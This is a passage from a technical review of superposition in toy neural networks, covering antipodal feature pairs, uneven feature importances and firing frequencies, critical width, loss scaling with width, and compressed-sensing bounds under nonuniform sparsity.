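The condition κ > 3 applies to the quadratic model and can give the wrong answer for the ReLU autoencoder. A feature that is 0 or 1, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, has κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which exceeds 3 only when p is below 0.21. But in the ReLU autoencoder, two equally important features of this kind have a lower loss as an antipodal pair up to about p = 0.38. Shi and colleagues also note that the centring of the features, the moment and the loss must be specified before the threshold can be used elsewhere.

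Scherlis and colleagues also compared the phase diagrams of the two networks, using six features in three or five dimensions and quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smoother relative of ReLU) activations. In their own network, when features are sparse, a feature's capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance grows. In the autoencoder, capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large region, which corresponds to antipodal pairs.

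They suggest a geometric reason. When the weights use all the capacity, features form groups that are perpendicular to each other, and within a group, each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length. Their network forms one large group, which can divide its capacity in any proportions but has to give low-capacity features short directions. This is not a problem in the quadratic model, where the best squared lengths are proportional to the capacities anyway. In the autoencoder, a stored feature needs a length near 1 to be reconstructed at the right size. Many small groups allow this, but each group's capacities have to add up to a whole number of dimensions.

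The autoencoder with six features in three dimensions also put features in superposition when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others, but the one with five dimensions didn't. The loss from pairing features is consistent with both results. With five dimensions, the network can store all six features using only one pair, made up of the two least important. With three dimensions, it would need three pairs, so the most important feature would have to be in one. It could instead give that feature its own dimension and store the other five as a pentagon, but this distorts them even when they fire alone. If one feature is 100 times as important as each of the others, three pairs have the lower loss once p is below about 0.009.

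### How a steep importance curve changes the count

When features are equally important and far outnumber the dimensions, doubling the width doubles the number of stored features. This no longer holds if importance falls along a fixed curve while the network gets wider. With importances 0.7ⁱ and p = 0.1, the pair rule gives four pairs at any width of four or more, because the fifth pair would join two features whose importances differ by a factor of about 25. The network then stores m + 4 features, which is 1.8 per dimension at m = 5, 1.4 at m = 10 and 1.2 at m = 20. Making the features rarer adds pairs slowly, about three for each tenfold reduction in p, until every dimension holds a pair.

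A steep importance curve also makes it harder for the network to store every feature. Ten dimensions can hold 20 features as ten antipodal pairs. If the features are equally important, this is better than dropping some of them at any p below 0.57. With importances 0.7ⁱ, the last pair is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.0023, because it makes the most important feature share its dimension with one nearly 900 times less important. Guo and colleagues gave all 10,000 features the same importance, so their critical width can't be carried over to networks with a steep curve.

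Counting features also takes more care when their importance varies. Bereska and colleagues note that Elhage and colleagues proposed the Frobenius count for features of equal importance. Unequal importance can leave some directions with intermediate lengths, so that several partly stored features add up to one in the count. Dimensionality alone can also mislead, because a very short direction perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1 even though the network has practically dropped the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* avoids such mistakes by checking the squared length separately.

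The trained network with 20 features in six dimensions at p = 0.1 stored ten features, far fewer than the recovery bound allows. At this density, ℓ1 minimisation recovers about 3.8 non-negative features per dimension when n is large, so six dimensions would hold about 23, more than the 20 available. But the ten least important features account for only 2.7% of the total importance. If the network uses the allocation that the pair rule gives, it leaves about 5% of the importance-weighted variance unexplained, compared with 52% of the unweighted variance.

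Extending the same importance curve from 20 features to 2,000, with p still at 0.1, would raise the width that ℓ1 minimisation needs from five or six dimensions to about 530. The 1,980 new features together hold less than 0.1% of the total importance, so the pair rule still gives ten stored features in six dimensions, with almost the same loss. The recovery bound gives the width needed to keep all n features, while the number a trained network stores depends on how many are important enough to justify the interference they cause.

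## Unequal firing frequencies

The importance curves in the previous section gave every feature the same firing probability. In real data, frequencies also differ. For example, a few words make up much of any text, and most words are rare. If the network drops feature i, the loss rises by about Iᵢpᵢ/3, so halving a feature's frequency reduces this increase as much as halving its importance does. But higher frequency, unlike higher importance, also makes a feature interfere with other features more often.

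### How frequency differs from importance

The loss of the network without the ReLU shows the difference. With the best biases, it is

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ Vᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ Vᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Vᵢ = pᵢ/3 − pᵢ²/4 is the variance of feature i, or about pᵢ/3 if the feature is rare. The first sum depends only on the product IᵢVᵢ, so frequency and importance are interchangeable there. In the second sum, feature i disturbs the output of feature j. Each term contains the importance of the disturbed feature and the frequency of the one that disturbs it.

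The ReLU network with two equally important features in one dimension gives a simple example. The expected error of an antipodal pair is now p₁p₂/3. Dropping feature 2 and guessing its average costs p₂/3 − p₂²/4. Sharing the dimension therefore has the lower loss when

p₁ < 1 − ¾p₂.

The frequency of feature 2 has little effect on whether it should share the dimension with feature 1 or be dropped, because a rarer feature 2 collides less often and also adds less error when dropped. Suppose feature 1 fires with probability 0.2. If feature 2 is equally frequent but a tenth as important, the network should drop it, since sharing gives a lower error only when both features fire with probability below 0.16. If feature 2 is equally important but a tenth as frequent, sharing has an error of 0.0013, against 0.0066 for dropping it. When the two share, the rare feature is read out less accurately, because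 it collides in 20% of its firings and the frequent feature in only 2%.

Frequency also determines which features should share a dimension. When features differ in importance but not in frequency, the loss depends on which features are in pairs but not on how they are matched. With unequal frequencies, each pair adds pᵢpⱼ/3, so the best arrangement puts the most frequent feature opposite the rarest. For four features with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01 in two dimensions, this gives a total error of 0.0013. Pairing the two most frequent features together and the two rarest together gives 0.0067, five times as much.

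### A pentagon with one unusual feature

Elhage and colleagues tested how firing frequency affects geometry by training networks with five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five fire with probability 0.05, their directions form a regular pentagon. The researchers then varied one feature's firing probability and held the others fixed.

As one of the five features fired more often, the other four directions moved away from its direction, and as it fired less often, they moved towards it. These changes were smooth until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. The pentagon then collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's direction shrank to zero. Because gradient descent often stops in the worse of the two arrangements, the researchers could plot the loss of both on either side of the jump. The two curves crossed at the jump, which confirmed a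 first-order phase change.

Rarity alone can justify dropping the fifth feature, although the pair calculation might suggest otherwise, because a pentagon distorts its features even when they fire alone. Two antipodal pairs reproduce any lone feature exactly, and at p = 0.05 their total error is 2p²/3, or 0.0017. With a squared length of 1.35 and a bias of −0.27, which is close to the best compromise for lone features, the pentagon has an expected error of about 0.0064 from inputs without the fifth feature. If the fifth feature fires with probability q, it adds about 0.06q to the loss of the pentagon and about q/3 to the loss of the two pairs. The two losses are equal at q ≈ 0.017, about a third of p. This rough estimate, which ignores the bending of the pentagon, is close to the observed jump.

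### Power-law frequencies

In larger networks, Guo and colleagues gave feature i a firing probability proportional to i^(−α), with n = 10,000 features and 10 active on average. All features fire equally often at α = 0, and a larger α makes the frequencies more uneven. At α = 0.2, the most frequent feature already fires about five times as often as the average feature.

As the network gets wider, it stores features roughly in order of frequency. The critical width increases with α, while the loss at a given width decreases.

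Guo and colleagues adapted their earlier approximation to explain the higher critical width, assuming that the network stores only the r most frequent features. The approximation captures the trend but treats all stored features alike. For large networks, it predicts that the loss above the critical width depends only on the average frequency, but the trained networks had lower losses when frequencies were uneven.

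Features that fire at unequal frequencies also take up unequal amounts of space. Guo and colleagues measure this space with a leverage score hᵢ, computed after scaling every stored direction to length 1. It is close to the upper limit on feature dimensionality used to prove Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ m. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to m, and the variance of the interference on feature i is proportional to 1/hᵢ. Expanding the loss around the solution for equal frequencies, they found that a more frequent feature should have a larger hᵢ, a bias nearer zero and a slightly shorter direction. The larger hᵢ leaves less interference to filter out, so the feature needs less correction. A network that kept the equal-frequency solution would have the same loss, to first order, as with equal frequencies, because the extra errors on frequent features balance the smaller errors on rare ones. Adjusting the space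 each feature gets lowers the loss by an amount proportional to Σᵢ (pᵢ − k/n)².

Trained networks at α = 0.2 changed in the predicted directions but by less than predicted, since the expansion is valid only for small differences in frequency. The critical width makes sense only for moderate exponents. The boundary between stored and dropped features was clear up to an exponent of about 1. With one active feature on average and α = 2, the lengths vary continuously with frequency even in narrow networks, so there is no such boundary.

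### Steep power laws and the scaling of the loss

For equally frequent features, the loss above the critical width falls as 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how far this law holds when frequencies follow a power law. They used the same kind of network, with one active feature on average, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every direction at each training step, so the network keeps only the frequent features, while reversing its sign pulls every direction towards length 1, so the network keeps them all.

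With little superposition, the loss comes almost entirely from dropped features. If the network stores the m most frequent features perfectly, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others. When the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1 and n is much larger than m, this total falls as m^(−(α−1)), so at α = 1.2 doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. For other frequency distributions, the loss does not follow a power law in m.

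With strong superposition, the loss fell as roughly 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, including exponential and linear ones. It fell faster only for steep power laws. Liu and colleagues summarise their measurements with

loss ∝ m^(−c), where c ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)},

so the exponent c starts to increase at α = 1.5 and reaches 2 at α = 2. At that point, doubling the width cuts the loss to a quarter, or to a half if the network has little superposition.

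The proposed explanation starts from the number of vectors that can all be nearly perpendicular. An equiangular tight frame in m dimensions has at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors. In the trained networks, about m²/2 features, mostly the frequent ones, had vectors longer than 1 with small overlaps. The remaining features had larger overlaps that didn't shrink as the network got wider. If the error on those rarer features dominates, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of features beyond rank m²/2. When the frequency of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−α), that total falls as m^(−2(α−1)).

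However, the term that falls more slowly normally dominates a sum of two power laws, while the rule above uses the faster one. The rule can hold only if training makes the error on the frequent features small enough to ignore. Liu and colleagues suggest that training does this when frequencies fall steeply, but they describe the rule as an empirical observation and can't predict where the switch occurs. They also scanned α only with n = 1,000 and widths from 10 to 100, and above about 45 dimensions m²/2 exceeds n, so no rare tail remains.

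The two groups also disagree about how the length of a feature's direction varies with its frequency. Frequent features had longer directions in Liu and colleagues' networks but shorter directions among the features that Guo and colleagues' networks stored. The added pull towards length 1 may explain the difference, since Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay. The steep regime may not matter much for text, because Liu and colleagues found that the frequencies of tokens, the word pieces that language models process, follow a power law with an exponent near 1.

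### What uneven frequencies do to the bound

A guarantee for every k-sparse vector takes no account of frequency, since it must also cover an input in which the k rarest features fire together. Frequencies matter only for bounds on typical inputs. The counting bound for such inputs depends on the number of sets of active features that are at all likely to occur. If features fire independently, this number is about 2 to the power Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H is the entropy function defined earlier, here measured in bits. A layer that carries b bits per dimension therefore needs about

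m ≥ Σᵢ H(pᵢ) / b

dimensions. H is a concave function, so for a fixed average number of active features the sum is largest when all the pᵢ are equal. For 10,000 features with p = 0.005, it is 454 bits, close to the 450 bits for exactly 50 active features. Any unevenness lowers it, because an observer can already guess which features are likely to be active.

Scarlett, Evans and Dey (2013), in *Compressed Sensing With Prior Information*, proved results of this type for noisy readings and a decoder that knows every pᵢ. The average entropy appears in both the sufficient and the necessary number of measurements. They concluded that sufficiently uneven frequencies allow significantly fewer measurements. The decoder in their proof of sufficiency is too slow to use, so they also added weights favouring the more probable entries to ℓ1 minimisation, the Lasso and matching pursuit. In simulations,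 all three did better than their standard versions.

Khajehnejad, Xu and colleagues (2010), in *Analyzing Weighted ℓ1 Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Nonuniform Sparse Models*, worked out the exact recovery threshold when entries fall into two classes with different probabilities of being nonzero. In their main example, half of the entries are nonzero with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.05. Their decoder minimises a weighted sum of absolute values, and the best weight on the sparser half is about 2.5 times the weight on the denser half. For entries of either sign, the earlier ℓ1 threshold formula gives about 471 measurements per 1,000 entries without weights and about 428 with the best weights.

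*"Compressed" Compressed Sensing* (Reeves and Gastpar, 2010) showed that knowing the distribution of the vector reduces the number of measurements needed in some cases, such as when the values are discrete or large errors are permitted, but not in many others. One case where it doesn't help is reading continuous values exactly, where the noiseless limit of Wu and Verdú is the average number of active features, whether or not the frequencies are equal.

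All these estimates assume that features fire independently, but real features don't. Prieto and colleagues trained a network with 800 hidden dimensions on Wikipedia text. The network represented the 522 most frequent words in a form of superposition that uses correlations between words, while 4,073 other words depended on the ReLU to filter out interference.

### Two frequency classes

Uneven frequencies have opposite effects on the bound and the critical width. We can see why by comparing two cases, each with 10,000 features and 50 active on average. In one, all features are equally frequent. In the other, 5,000 are frequent and 5,000 are rare.

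For the trained network, the approximation of Guo and colleagues extends to this case if each stored feature has its own bias. In the limit of rare features, the loss from storing feature i is about 2σ_v² pᵢ (k/m) ln(1/pᵢ). Storing one more feature j adds its own error and also increases the interference on every other stored feature. Together these cost

(2σ_v² pⱼ / m) × [ k ln(1/pⱼ) + Σᵢ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) ],

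while dropping the feature costs about (v̄² + σ_v²) pⱼ. The factor pⱼ cancels. A rare feature is worth little, but storing it also costs little, and its rarity remains only in the logarithm. This logarithm grows as the feature gets rarer, because a rarer feature needs a stronger bias. The network stores every feature once the rarest one is worth storing. For values between 0 and 2, this happens at

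m* ≈ ½ [ k ln(1/p_min) + Σᵢ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) ],

where p_min is the lowest firing probability. When all frequencies are equal, both terms are k ln(n/k), as before.

| | All at 0.005 | Half at 0.009, half at 0.001 | Half at 0.0099, half at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the active set | 454 bits | 427 bits | 408 bits |
| ℓ1 minimisation, non-negative entries, no weights | 307 | 307 | 307 |
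| ℓ1 minimisation, non-negative entries, best weights | 307 | 283 | 265 |
| Estimated critical width | 265 | 296 | 347 |

The second term in the formula for m* is nearly the entropy. In natural logarithms, Σᵢ H(pᵢ) is about Σᵢ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) + k, so this term falls when the frequencies become uneven. The first term rises because it depends only on the rarest feature. The counting bound has no such term and weights each feature's logarithm by its firing frequency, so the 5,000 features with p = 0.0001 add only 7 bits to the total. In training, whether a feature is worth representing depends on its own benefits and drawbacks, and a feature that rarely fires can still be the last to become worth representing.

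Between these extremes, the network stores the features in stages. By the estimate in the middle column of the table, it stores all 5,000 frequent features at 212 dimensions. The first rare feature becomes worth storing at 261 dimensions, and the last at 296. A network with 230 dimensions would therefore store half the features, or about 22 per dimension, and the half it drops accounts for only about 10% of the variance. If all features fired equally often, the same estimate would give about 8,700 stored features at 230 dimensions, or 38 per dimension.

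Above the critical width, the loss follows the entropy term, and the total over all stored features is 2σ_v² (k/m) Σᵢ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ). In the middle column, this is 7% lower than for equal frequencies. This reduction comes only from giving each feature its own bias. Giving frequent features more space, as trained networks do, would lower the loss further.

The estimated widths are more useful for comparison than as predictions, since the limiting formula already gives values that are too low when all frequencies are equal. The estimates also depend on the assumptions about biases. If all stored features had to share one bias, storing the rare class in the middle column would lower the loss only above about 370 dimensions.

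The critical width also rises by different amounts for different uneven distributions. If 1,000 features fire with probability 0.041 and the other 9,000 with probability 0.001, the entropy falls to 350 bits, but the estimated critical width is only 269. The frequent features account for most of the firing and need weaker biases, which almost offsets the extra width needed for the rare features.
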